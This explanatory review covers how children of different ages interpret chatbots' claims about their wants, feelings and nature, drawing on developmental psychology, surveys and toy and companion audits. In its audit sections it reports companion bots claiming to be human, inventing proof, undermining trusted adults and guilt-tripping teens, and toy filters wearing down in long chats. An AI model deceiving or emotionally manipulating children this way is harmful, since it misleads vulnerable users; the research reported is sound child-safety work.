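# How children interpret what chatbots say about their intentions and agency

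## What chatbots are and what children understand about minds at each age

A chatbot is any system that converses with a user in ordinary language, by text or voice, such as ChatGPT, Alexa or a toy bear that answers questions. Many chatbots talk about themselves in the words people use for their own minds. One might tell a child, "I want to help you, and I would never hurt you." Developmental psychologists have studied for decades how children understand such words when a person says them. Research on how children understand them when a machine says them is newer and more limited, and much of it predates the chatbots that children use now.

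How a child understands the sentence depends on what the child knows about minds. A two-year-old who knows that people try to get what they want may hear only that the speaker is friendly. By five, most children also know that people can be mistaken, so they can understand that a helper may mean well and still give bad help. A ten-year-old may wonder why the speaker wants to be believed. Psychologists call this knowledge theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by what someone believes, wants and intends. The second half of the sentence, "I would never hurt you", also works as a promise, and children's understanding of promises develops separately.

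### How a language model comes to write "I want"

Most new chatbots run on a large language model. Developers first train this program on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of a passage, then train it further to behave as an assistant or a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes what each stage contributes.

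In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document and learns to predict what comes next. The documents include stories, speeches and forum arguments, so predicting them well requires keeping track of the people in them. In one example, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. People and characters in these documents often say "I want", and the model learns the contexts in which they say it.

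In the second stage, post-training, developers set up dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model to produce more of the replies they like (helpful, accurate) and fewer of those they don't. The model still predicts text, but it now predicts what a helpful assistant would say next. "I want to help you" is a very likely line for such a character, so the model can produce it without anyone having scripted it. The maker of a toy or companion app can also shape the character with a written prompt. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the chatbot as playing whatever part the prompt sketches, and point out that the conversation then extends or overwrites the sketch.

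Some chatbot self-descriptions are plainly human in origin. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward its expressions of distress or joy, and think the model is probably predicting how a human in the Assistant's position would react. This is a developer's account of its own product, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is. Developers can also train a chatbot to say it has no emotions, so "I don't have feelings" comes from the same process as "I want to help you", and the chatbot's word alone is not enough reason to believe either statement.

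### Three things "goal" can mean

People may say a chatbot has a goal because its behaviour tends towards an outcome, because it plays a character who has that goal, or because it feels a desire. People dispute all three, but they disagree about different things in each case.

Behaviour directed at an outcome is the easiest to test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. In its 2025 tests of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, but most models were not fully goal-directed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside a model while it steered through a grid towards a target. They found a coarse internal map of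 the model's position and the target's, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map.

The behaviour is real, but philosophers disagree about whether to call it "wanting". Daniel Dennett observed that the practical way to predict a chess program is to say that it "wants" to protect its queen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is a method of prediction and doesn't establish what the program is. Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has a desire if and only if assuming that it is rational and has that desire predicts its actions well enough (*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026). On this view, a chatbot that reliably acts as if it wants to help does want to help. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a related but more cautious view, that everyday talk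 of a model's beliefs and desires is a reasonable default unless evidence defeats it, much as it is for animals. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the term "quasi-desires". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) takes the most sceptical position, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. If that is right, a chatbot's "I want to help you" has no literal meaning, so it is neither true nor false.

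The character sense is less mysterious. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to speak of the Assistant's goals for the same reason it makes sense to speak of David's and Linda's. "The Assistant wants to help" is then true in roughly the same way as "Winnie-the-Pooh wants honey." They leave open whether anything else in the system has goals. The underlying model might have goals of its own and play the Assistant to serve them, or it might be a neutral engine that runs the character and wants nothing.

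Felt desire, meaning wanting that is consciously experienced, has the weakest support in present systems. Freire and colleagues report a 2020 survey that asked professional philosophers whether the AI systems of the day were conscious. Only 3.39% answered yes or leaned that way, while 82.42% answered no or leaned towards no. In a later survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Most experts, then, would call "I want" untrue of the systems they were asked about if it meant felt desire, but many would not rule out felt desire in future systems.

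Adults can distinguish these senses with some effort. English uses "want" for all of them, so a child can't tell from the sentence alone which one is meant.

### Agency and experience

Research on how people attribute minds has its own way of dividing the territory. It comes mostly from Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, who collected 2,399 completed online surveys. Each survey took a single question, such as which of two characters is more able to feel pain, and put it to the respondent for every pairing of 13 characters. The cast included a baby, a five-year-old girl, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a sociable robot. Eighteen of the questions concerned mental capacities. A factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, sorted the 18 into two sets:

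- **Agency**: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.
- **Experience**: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.

Agency is the capacity to form intentions, plan, choose and act, and experience is the capacity to feel. Respondents could attribute one without much of the other, as when they gave God much agency and little experience. The two were also linked to different moral judgements. The more agency respondents attributed to a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), while reluctance to harm a character was more strongly correlated with experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Desire is listed under experience, with hunger and joy, and planning is listed under agency. A chatbot that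 says "I want to help you" is therefore using a word for experience, even though it may only be entitled to make a claim about what it does.

There are reasons to be cautious about dividing minds into experience and agency. The respondents were adults, aged 30 on average, and experience accounted for 88% of the variance, compared with 8% for agency. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call the two-part conclusion premature, and their own results suggest three groups of capacities, which they label body, heart and mind. People do still roughly separate thinking from feeling when they judge language models. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, asked 470 American adults to rate 40 capacities of such models from 1 to 7. "Mind" items, such as working toward a goal, averaged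 4.68, while "body" items, such as having desires, averaged 1.66.

In the same experiment, which included no children, a video of under five minutes that portrayed language models as companions raised these ratings. Participants who watched it gave an average rating of 3.37 across all 40 items, compared with 2.89 for people who saw no video. Chen and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the increase was limited to one kind of capacity. Videos about how the models predict words, or how to use them as tools, made little difference.

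### What children understand about human minds, by age

The table gives the usual order in which children come to understand other people. The ages are approximate, and all the tests are about human characters.

| Usual age | What the child understands | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| First year or so | People act towards goals | A hand keeps reaching for one of two toys. The toys swap places. Does the infant look longer when the hand goes for the other toy? |
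| About 2 to 3 | People want different things | The child prefers the cookie, but Mr. Jones likes carrots. Which snack will he choose? |
| About 4 to 5 | People can believe what is false | Maxi's mother moves his chocolate while he is out. Where will he look for it? |
| About 6 to 8 | People have beliefs about beliefs | Two friends each learn, separately, that the ice-cream van has moved. Where does one think the other has gone to buy ice cream? |
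| Later childhood onwards | People have mixed motives and speak to persuade | A woman who loves her kittens tells a hesitant buyer that she will have to drown them if nobody takes them. Why does she say that? |

The Mr. Jones item belongs to a five-step scale for preschoolers that Wellman and Liu published in 2004. *The Theory of Mind Scale* (Success for Kids with Hearing Loss, 2014) reproduces the scale. The easiest step is understanding that people can want different things, and the hardest is understanding that someone can feel one thing and show another. A child who has not reached that last step has little reason to suspect that a speaker who sounds cheerful may not feel cheerful.

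The false-belief test has by far the most data behind it. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They were right half the time at 44 months and about three-quarters of the time at 56 months. The younger children consistently said that Maxi would look where the chocolate really was, as though he must know what they knew. It made no difference whether Maxi was a real person, a doll, a puppet or a figure on video, which suggests that children will reason this way about a pretend person too, though it doesn't show what they assume about a machine.

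Some researchers think children achieve this much earlier. *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind* cites work in which toddlers under three pass when the task makes fewer demands on them, and experiments in which infants' spontaneous reactions seem to track false beliefs. Other laboratories have failed to replicate some of the infant results. The later ages are a safer guide to how a child will interpret a spoken sentence, because the standard tests also require the child to follow a story and answer a question about it.

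A listener needs to understand beliefs about beliefs to think "it wants me to believe that it wants to help". *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* gives an example in which David thinks that Jack believes that Jessica knows there is a newspaper on the table. According to research reviewed in *Desires and beliefs*, this ability begins to appear at around five or six, about 65% of children pass tests of it by seven, and all typically developing children pass by eleven. The age depends partly on the test. Children start to pass at seven when the test story is long, and at five when it is shorter and has fewer characters. Understanding of persuasion and mixed motives has no comparable milestone. It is part of what researchers call advanced theory of mind, which develops mainly between six and ten and continues to develop throughout life.

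Children of the same age differ widely. In *Concurrent associations between mothers' references to internal states and children's social understanding*, only 27.5% of a middle-childhood sample passed a test of beliefs about beliefs, far below the 65% just mentioned. Within that sample, passing was associated with stronger verbal ability and less social disadvantage, but not with age. In *Late, but not early, arriving younger siblings foster firstborns' understanding*, Paine, Pearce and colleagues (2018) gave such a test to 229 seven-year-olds and found that those with younger siblings did better, unless the sibling had arrived early. Results also vary by country. In Wellman and colleagues' data, an Australian child's odds of passing a false-belief test were 2.27 times those of an American child of the same age, and an American child's were 1.48 times those of a Japanese child. Deaf children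 whose hearing parents do not sign fluently with them have often reached these milestones years late, apparently because they miss so much talk about what people think and feel. An audience of seven-year-olds is therefore likely to include some who can see through a sales pitch and many who cannot yet follow a story about what one person thinks another believes.

### How many children use chatbots

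The most detailed recent figures come from *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's eSafety Commissioner on a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. The report separates assistants, which companies market for tasks and learning, from companion chatbots, which they market as friends, partners or sources of support.

| Age | Ever used an assistant | Ever used a companion chatbot |
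|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 64% | 6% |
| 13–15 | 86% | 10% |
| 16–17 | 89% | 9% |
| All, 10–17 | 78% | 8% |

ChatGPT was by far the most widely used, and 70% of all the children had tried it. About 16% of all the children used an assistant or companion at least daily. The two products overlap more in use than in marketing. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used one for something personal or social, such as getting health advice or talking through feelings. Among users of either product, the youngest group was the most likely to "hang out" or chat about shared interests (21% of those aged 10 to 12, against 15% of the older groups). What an assistant says about itself therefore reaches many more children than what a companion app says about itself, sometimes in similar conversations.

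These are self-reports from an online panel that recruited children through their parents, so some children may not have reported using companions. Among parents whose child had used a companion, 43% knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant. Herbert and colleagues also left out home assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and surveyed nobody under ten.

That last gap is a problem because children's understanding of minds changes fastest at ages within it. An American survey by Bickham, Schwamm and Izenman in 2024 did cover children aged three to twelve, and found that 87% had access to an AI-powered device and half used one daily. But it counted smartphones as well as voice assistants, and having access to a phone doesn't mean that a child talks to a chatbot. Neither survey reports how many four-year-olds regularly talk to a chatbot built on a large language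 model.

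## Sorting what chatbots say about themselves to children

A self-description is anything a chatbot says about its own nature, goals, feelings, choices or conduct. A child who hears "I want to help you, and I would never hurt you" can believe one part and doubt the other. It therefore helps to split a self-description into separate statements and sort them before predicting how a child will interpret it.

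The eight headings below are a practical way to sort these statements, not a validated scale. Most of the examples come from three audits in which adults tested products that children use. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested talking toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, also covers toys. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) covers Character AI, a platform where users create and talk to companion characters.

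| Heading | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Kumma, a teddy bear, introduced itself as "your best AI friend" | Murray and colleagues |
| Goals and wants | Miko 3, a small robot, on holding the tester's hand: "I wish I could" | Common Sense Media |
| Feelings and care | Miko 3, on its chats with the tester: "They make me so happy" | Common Sense Media |
| Choices and refusals | Miko 3, on a mature topic: "I think a grown-up could help explain it better" | Murray and colleagues |
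| Promises | Miko 3: "I'll be here whenever you want to come back" | Murray and colleagues |
| Its own mistakes | "Sorry, I got that wrong" | Invented example |
| Harm it might do or suffer | Characters threatened to use weapons against adults who tried to separate them from the child | ParentsTogether Action |
| Lines in character | Grok, a stuffed rocket: "Catch you later, space explorer" | Murray and colleagues |

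In the toy tests, a researcher told Miko 3 that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked it what his favourite colour was. The robot replied that it did not know, which was the closest any of the toys came to explaining a mistake.

The statements under each heading have to be checked differently. Anyone can look up whether a product is a machine. Checking a promise takes longer, because someone has to see what the product does later. Common Sense Media found toys presented as always available that limit free use to 30 hours a month. If one of these toys says "I'll be here whenever you want," the statement stops being true when the free hours run out. Nobody has a comparable way to check a claim about feelings, such as "They make me so happy."

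A false statement goes under the same heading as it would if it were true. For example, a "dermatologist" on Character AI told a tester posing as a 13-year-old that it was a real human, and this claim goes under what the chatbot is. Claims of friendship go under feelings and care, since a friend is supposed to care about you. "Your best AI friend" goes under both headings because it also says that the chatbot is an AI.

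Refusals are easy to misclassify because toys often word them as something else. When asked about mature topics, the toy rocket Grok often replied "I'm not sure about that" and changed the subject. Murray and colleagues count this as a guardrail, a restriction the company built in. A child who takes the words literally will conclude that the toy doesn't know the answer.

### A transcript, sentence by sentence

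In one Common Sense Media test, an adult tester asked the Miko 3 robot whether the two could talk all night, then said they might have a crush on it, then asked whether it ever wished it could hold the tester's hand. The robot's replies fall into the following categories.

| Miko 3's words | Main heading | Second heading |
|---|---|---|
| "Of course." | Promises | Choices and refusals |
| "What is your favorite animal and why do you like it?" | None (a question about the child) | |
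| "Brushes, blushes, and hides." | Lines in character | Feelings and care |
| "I wish I could." | Goals and wants | What it is |
| "Holding hands would be a nice way to show friendship." | Feelings and care | |

Sentences that fall under two headings are the most likely to mislead. "I wish I could" implies that the robot Miko can't hold hands, which is true, and that it would like to, which is doubtful. A researcher who asked only "Can Miko hold your hand?" might get a correct answer without learning that the child now thinks Miko wants to.

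"Brushes, blushes, and hides" is a stage direction that the robot Miko speaks aloud. Children who recognise it as storytelling take it as a game, while others take it to mean that Miko is embarrassed. A statement under the heading "lines in character" therefore almost always needs a second heading, because the first shows who is supposed to be speaking and the others cover what that speaker claims.

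### What testers heard

Murray and colleagues bought four toys in 2025 and could fully test three: Kumma, Miko 3 and Curio's Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name. The fourth, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet and produced only one line: "Hello my buddy, I'm so glad to see you." All four presented themselves as a friend or buddy from the start, but their later replies were less consistent. Grok answered one goodbye with a cheerful sign-off and another with "Oh, no. Bummer", and Miko 3 sometimes said it would be sad if the tester left. Murray and colleagues warn that the toys gave different answers to the same question and that the printed replies are only a sample. Their tests show that a toy can produce such lines, but not how often a child would hear them.

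Common Sense Media tested three toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, using set questions and free play on accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. When a tester raised concerns about using the toy too much, Bondu answered, "I'm real as your friend." A child could hear that as a claim about what Bondu is or as a claim that it cares, and only the second is even arguably what the words mean. Common Sense Media also rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children, but that figure covers matters such as drugs, self-harm and risky advice, so it doesn't measure how often the toys mislead children about themselves.

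The testers' own wording shaped some of the warmest replies. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that toys agreed when a tester called them a best friend, and that they said things such as "I really look forward to our chats." In the Miko 3 transcript that Common Sense Media printed, the tester used those words first, right after "I love you", and the robot echoed them. A child still hears the echoed statement, but it is weaker evidence that the toy says such things unprompted. Other lines reached the public without a transcript. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko to a Senate hearing and objected to its telling children "I'm your best friend."

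Companion characters went further than the toys, at least in claiming to be human. Researchers for ParentsTogether Action created five personas aged 12 to 15 and picked ten Character AI bots for each. They spent 15 minutes with every bot, then another 30 to 60 minutes or more with the 26 that kept up a lively conversation. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies and classified 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction. These included replies in which bots insisted they were real people, made up evidence for it, and cast doubt on trusted adults who disagreed. Some bots claimed to feel abandoned while the child was away.

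The total is a poor guide to what an ordinary teenager would encounter in an evening, because the researchers chose popular bots, dropped the dull ones and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. But chatbots claimed to be human in other tests too. AFP's *AI companions present risks for young users, US watchdog warns* (2025) names Nomi, Character AI and Replika as companions that Common Sense Media tested that year. CSBA's *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors* reports that companions routinely claimed to be real and to have emotions and consciousness, and that some claimed to eat or sleep. In Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids' Friends*, Common Sense Media accused companions of misleading users with claims of "realness". Michael Robb, presenting the organisation's findings, said that Meta AI "pretends to be real people".

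These companions made their claims despite disclaimers. A disclaimer also falls under "what it is", so a teenager can get contradictory answers from the same product, one from the company and one from the character.

All the groups behind these audits campaign for children's safety, and several want minors kept off such products, so they have a reason to publish the worst replies. There is little other evidence to compare with their findings. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) notes that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing.

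Surveys of children give a rough idea of how common these experiences are, but not of what the chatbots said. In the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues, 13% of children who had used an assistant or companion felt that it had tried to control them in some way. Children of the Digital Age's *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026) gives some of the figures from a report on artificial intimacy that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published in November 2026: 35% of recent chatbot users aged 13 to 17 had role-played with one, and 69% of users aged 8 to 17 felt supported by the chatbot they used. It is therefore common for British teenagers who use chatbots to see them speak in character, and many children find something like care in a chatbot's replies.

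### Assistants, companions and toys, in short and long chats

The toy and companion audits each cover one kind of product, so they can't be compared directly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested assistants and companions together, in 180 conversations with ten systems. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that companions from mainstream companies carried more risk than general assistants. But the tests were about hateful beliefs, so any difference in how the two kinds of product describe themselves is an inference.

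With that caution, what chatbots say about themselves seems to vary by type. Assistants are so well known for disclaimers that some children can predict the phrase "As an AI language model". Companion characters may deny being AI. The toys Murray and colleagues tested fell between the two. In short chats they mostly deflected mature questions, as a cautious assistant would, but they presented themselves as friends.

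The underlying model does not explain the difference, because Kumma ran by default on GPT-4o, which OpenAI also offered in ChatGPT. FoloToy, the bear's maker, gave it the opening line about being a best friend. Herbert and colleagues also point out that assistants and companions increasingly share features such as memory and personalisation. Someone judging a product will learn more from what it says than from whether the company calls it an assistant.

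Replies can also change over long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows. Kumma was a clear example. Early in a chat it would give a little information on a mature topic and try to change the subject, but in conversations of up to an hour it discussed sex explicitly and introduced new ideas of its own. Grok kept to its limits. Miko 3 retained so little from one prompt to the next that earlier exchanges could hardly affect its replies.

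PIRG repeated the exercise in 2026 with seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the filters on two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, became less reliable as conversations continued. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a similar decline in mainstream chatbots within ten prompts.

These tests covered only forbidden topics and did not measure whether disclaimers such as "I'm a robot and I don't have feelings" wear off as refusals do. That seems likely, because developers use the same training and written prompts to produce both, and a long conversation can override either. A tester who asks "Are you real?" only in the first minute could easily miss the change.

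### Which features make a chatbot seem to have a mind

A chatbot's explicit descriptions of itself are only part of what leads children to anthropomorphise it, or attribute human characteristics to it. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 using chatbots built on large language models. They looked for features that the original researchers had linked to anthropomorphism and organised them using a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues.

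In Epley's theory, people see human qualities in nonhuman things for three reasons. People know most about humans, so they use that knowledge to interpret things that resemble humans ("elicited agent knowledge"). They want to understand and predict what is around them ("effectance motivation"). They also want company, especially when they lack it ("sociality motivation").

| Feature | Studies | Examples | Link to Epley's theory |
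|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like persona | 19 | A backstory, a gendered voice, saying "I" | Knowledge of humans |
| Supportive companionship | 16 | "Your AI friend", sympathy, jokes | Wish for company |
| Adaptive help | 14 | Questions that get harder as the child improves | Wish to understand and predict |
| Non-human character | 10 | An emu, a penguin, a talking tree or lagoon | Added by the reviewers |

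The theory fits adaptive help least well. In Epley's account, people explain things in human terms partly to reduce uncertainty, and a chatbot that helps reliably should leave less uncertainty to reduce. A child may instead think that anything that teaches like a teacher has a teacher's intentions.

The talking tree is the most useful case for designers. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone can be enough to make a chatbot seem to have a mind, and that giving it a robot face may therefore do less than companies hope. The warning is reasonable but stronger than the evidence, because several of the non-human characters also had voices, cartoon faces or movements, and the review does not separate the effects of these from the effect of conversation. The counts record only how many studies mentioned a feature, so 19 against 10 does not mean that a persona has nearly twice the effect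 of an animal character.

Jayathilake and Ma also grouped children's responses. In 20 studies, children treated the chatbot as a friend, teacher, playmate or other social partner. In 12, they explained its failures in human terms, suggesting that a silent chatbot was tired, scared or even dead. When a product doesn't explain its mistakes, some children will supply their own explanation. Another 12 studies describe politeness towards chatbots alongside feelings of inferiority or, in one case, deliberate abuse. In 10, children tested the relationship by confiding in the chatbot or by asking its age, its favourite things or whether it was happy. These questions invite the statements that the auditors collected, so the auditors' leading prompts are less artificial than they first appear. In the remaining group of 8 studies, children knew that the chatbot was a program and still treated it as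 having thoughts or preferences.

The review describes some age patterns, but the evidence for them is weak. It reports romantic attachment and deliberate abuse only among adolescents, and both findings come from a single study. Many of the original papers gave no detailed ages, and the reviewers assigned each study to every developmental stage its participants spanned.

Most of the 35 studies lasted one session or a few short ones, so they captured children's first reactions but not what they think of a chatbot after six months. Twenty-eight used OpenAI's models, many of which have since been replaced. Only three studies were purely quantitative. Most of the chatbots were educational, and few resembled the companions on Character AI. Twelve-year-olds appeared in 21 studies, more than any other age, while very few studies included children under six, although Curio markets Grok for children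 from the age of three.

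## Estimating what a child of a given age thinks a chatbot is

When the robot Miko 3 tells a child that their chats make it happy, the child's reaction depends on what the child thinks the robot is. A four-year-old who believes it has feelings hears that a friend is happy, while a twelve-year-old who believes it has none may hear only a polite phrase from a product.

Most of the children whom researchers have interviewed, at least those older than three or four, do not think talking machines are alive. Many of them do say that such a machine can think, and a smaller share say that it can feel. A child can therefore believe that a machine thinks and feels without believing that it is alive. Most of the evidence concerns smart speakers and robots, and all of it depends on what children tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they believe.

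### Is it alive?

Xu's 2020 dissertation, *Learning with Conversational Agents*, has the most detailed answers from preschoolers. Xu and Mark Warschauer published that part as a conference paper the same year. Twenty-eight children aged three to six each spent about 40 minutes with a Google Home Mini, a small round smart speaker. It asked them a few personal questions, read them a story and then answered any questions they had. Afterwards, an experimenter asked each child what they had been talking to.

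Sixteen children (57%) named an artifact, such as a machine, a phone or a robot. Five (18%) said it was a human or a girl. The other seven (25%) put it in neither category. One called it "something very special that can talk like us but not a person", and another "a sound we can't see". The five who said it was human were all three-year-olds, while every six-year-old called it an artifact. This age pattern comes from an average of only seven children per year of age.

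The children also drew what they thought the speaker was. Half the drawings showed technology, often a circle packed with wires, batteries and microphones. Five showed a face or an incomplete human figure, including a girl without arms or legs. Xu thinks even the children who saw the speaker as human had noticed that it lacked some human parts.

The seven who chose neither category are harder to interpret. Xu draws on the psychologist Peter Kahn's suggestion that talking machines may be leading children to form a new category, between living and non-living things, for which English has no word. Some of the seven may simply not have known what to call an unfamiliar device, since about a fifth of the children had never used one.

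Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues questioned three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults before and after they met a robot (*Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*). The three-year-olds stood out for making "animism errors", attributing biological as well as psychological properties to the robot. By about six, children know that smart speakers are not living things, according to Hamzagic's *Alexa, are you real?*, a short review written for a university laboratory.

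Older children can often say what the machine is. In *Alexa, what are you?*, Festerling and Siraj (2020) ran focus groups and games with 27 children aged six to ten. Some of the children explained voice assistants in terms of computer chips and hard disks. Some also argued that people have to put their own intelligence into the machines they build, so a machine can never be more intelligent than its maker. A child may find this harder to believe of a chatbot that can answer more questions than any adult the child has met.

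Children who say a machine is *like* a person may not believe it is one. Cohn and colleagues (2024) had children aged seven to twelve and adults talk to Alexa, then asked how much it was like a real person. Roughly 30 to 40% of each group said it was, and the small difference between children and adults was not statistically significant. Presumably few of those adults thought Alexa was alive. Both they and the children may have been thinking of its voice or manners. A figure such as "a third of children think Alexa is like a real person" is therefore poor evidence that children are confused about what Alexa is.

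### Does it think, and does it feel?

After asking the children what the speaker was, the experimenter in Xu's study asked what it could do.

| The speaker can... | Children who agreed (of 28) |
|---|---|
| be smart | 93% |
| remember their conversation well | 86% |
| feel emotion | 68% |
| like others as a friend | 64% |
| see | 25% |

Nineteen of the 28 children said the speaker felt emotion, but only five had called it human, so at least 14 attributed emotion to something they had just described as a machine, or as neither a machine nor a person. Telling such a child that the speaker is only a machine would not settle for them whether it can be sad.

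Children also gave different reasons for different abilities. They usually judged that the speaker was smart from how it talked, and one said it had a good memory because it "just repeated what I told her", which Xu had programmed it to do. For feelings, children pointed to how they had treated it. One girl thought the speaker liked her because she had been nice to it, and another child thought it might have been sad when she wasn't listening to the story. When asked about talking or listening, they looked for a mouth or ears, and if they found none, they explained the ability by hidden parts or magic.

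The figures for feelings, including the 68%, come from children who had just heard the speaker claim to have tastes of its own. When a child named a favourite colour, the speaker replied that this was its favourite colour too. The share might be lower with a machine that made no such claims, and higher with one like Miko 3, which makes many.

Studies of older children show the same gap between thinking and feeling. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues (2021) found that children aged six to ten attributed some mental and social abilities to a familiar voice assistant, and that the younger ones attributed more. Andries and Robertson found that children aged six to eleven knew that people had made and programmed smart speakers, but still overestimated the speakers' intelligence. Hamzagic interprets the two studies as showing that even older children are unsure whether smart speakers have feelings.

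In Brink (2018), children aged three to seventeen watched short videos of a humanoid robot and answered questions about its agency (planning and acting) and its experience (feeling). The study grouped them by their whole pattern of answers, which averages can hide. Over half attributed little of either to the robot. Another quarter attributed a lot of agency but little experience. Fewer than a quarter showed any other pattern, including attributing a lot of both. Because the age range is so wide, a designer can't infer much about five-year-olds from these proportions.

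Even a child who correctly says that a machine stores information may misunderstand how it does so. In a study by Dietz and colleagues (2023), children watched someone tell different things to two smart speakers that shared information over the internet. Adults worked out that both speakers would have all the information given to either one. Some children thought that each would know only what it had heard, as two people would.

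### How talking and moving change the answers

A chatbot may be a voice in a speaker or a toy with a face and arms. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, tested how much the form matters by asking 127 American children aged four to eleven about three devices: the Alexa smart speaker, which talks but doesn't move; the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which moves but doesn't talk; and Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot that does both.

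For each device, the child watched a video of 17 to 20 seconds and then answered questions such as whether it had feelings, "like happy and sad". A child who said yes then said how much (a little bit, a medium amount or a lot), which gave a score from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot". The questions also covered thinking, knowing good from bad, being scared, getting upset, hunger, pain, tickling, choice and mistreatment. Children also said whether the device was more like a computer or a person, and by how much, on a scale from 0 to 5.

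Factor analysis, which Gray and colleagues used with adults, grouped the abilities into two sets. "Mind" included thinking and knowing good from bad, and "Experience" included pain, hunger and fear. Questions about hitting and yelling formed a third group.

| Device | Mind (0–3) | Experience (0–3) | Computer (0) or person (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Alexa | 1.06 | No reliable difference from Roomba | 1.07 |
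| Nao | 1.19 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

Whether a device talks seems to matter most to whether children believe it can think. They rated Alexa, a plain grey cylinder, about as capable of thinking as a robot with a head, arms and legs. A humanlike body mattered more to whether they believed a device could feel things like pain and hunger, and they rated Alexa no higher than a vacuum cleaner on these.

Children's answers about emotions went with their answers about different abilities depending on the device. For Roomba, "having feelings" and "choosing to move" went with hunger and pain. For Alexa, getting upset and having feelings went mainly with thinking, while being scared went with both thinking and bodily sensations. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that children saw Alexa roughly as something that thinks and feels but has no bodily sensations. A child may therefore find it believable when a smart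 speaker says "I'm sad" but absurd when it says "I'm hungry."

This also makes the scores in the table harder to compare. Each device's score averaged the abilities that went together for that device, so Alexa's Mind score probably includes some emotions that Roomba's does not. Comparing three devices also can't isolate the effect of talking or moving, because they differ in shape, size and familiarity too. An older experiment, reported in *Children use appearance and origin of motion to categorize robots*, came closer by varying how robots behaved. Preschoolers attributed more psychological properties to a robot when it behaved more like a living thing, but about the same biological properties. So a toy that behaves more like a living thing may seem to children to have more of a mind without seeming more alive.

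### What changes between four and eleven

In Flanagan and colleagues' study, the Mind score fell by 0.16 points with each year of age, and the Experience score fell by 0.18 to 0.25 points, depending on the device. If the decline is steady, Alexa's Mind score would be about 1.6 at age four, between "a little bit" and "a medium amount" on the children's answer scale, and about 0.5 at age eleven, between "no" and "a little bit".

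However, age made no reliable difference to whether children thought a device was more like a computer or a person. Four-year-olds and eleven-year-olds broadly agreed that Alexa was like a computer, but disagreed about what such a computer could do. This is probably the study's most useful finding for anyone writing a chatbot's lines, because a child's correct answer to "Is it a computer?" gives little idea of what else the child believes about it.

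It is less clear why the scores fall. Children's experience with technology, as reported by their parents, was not related to their answers once age was taken into account, but the measure was crude because it counted types of device rather than hours of use. Children also attribute fewer humanlike abilities to animals and spirits as they get older, so part of the change may not be specific to machines.

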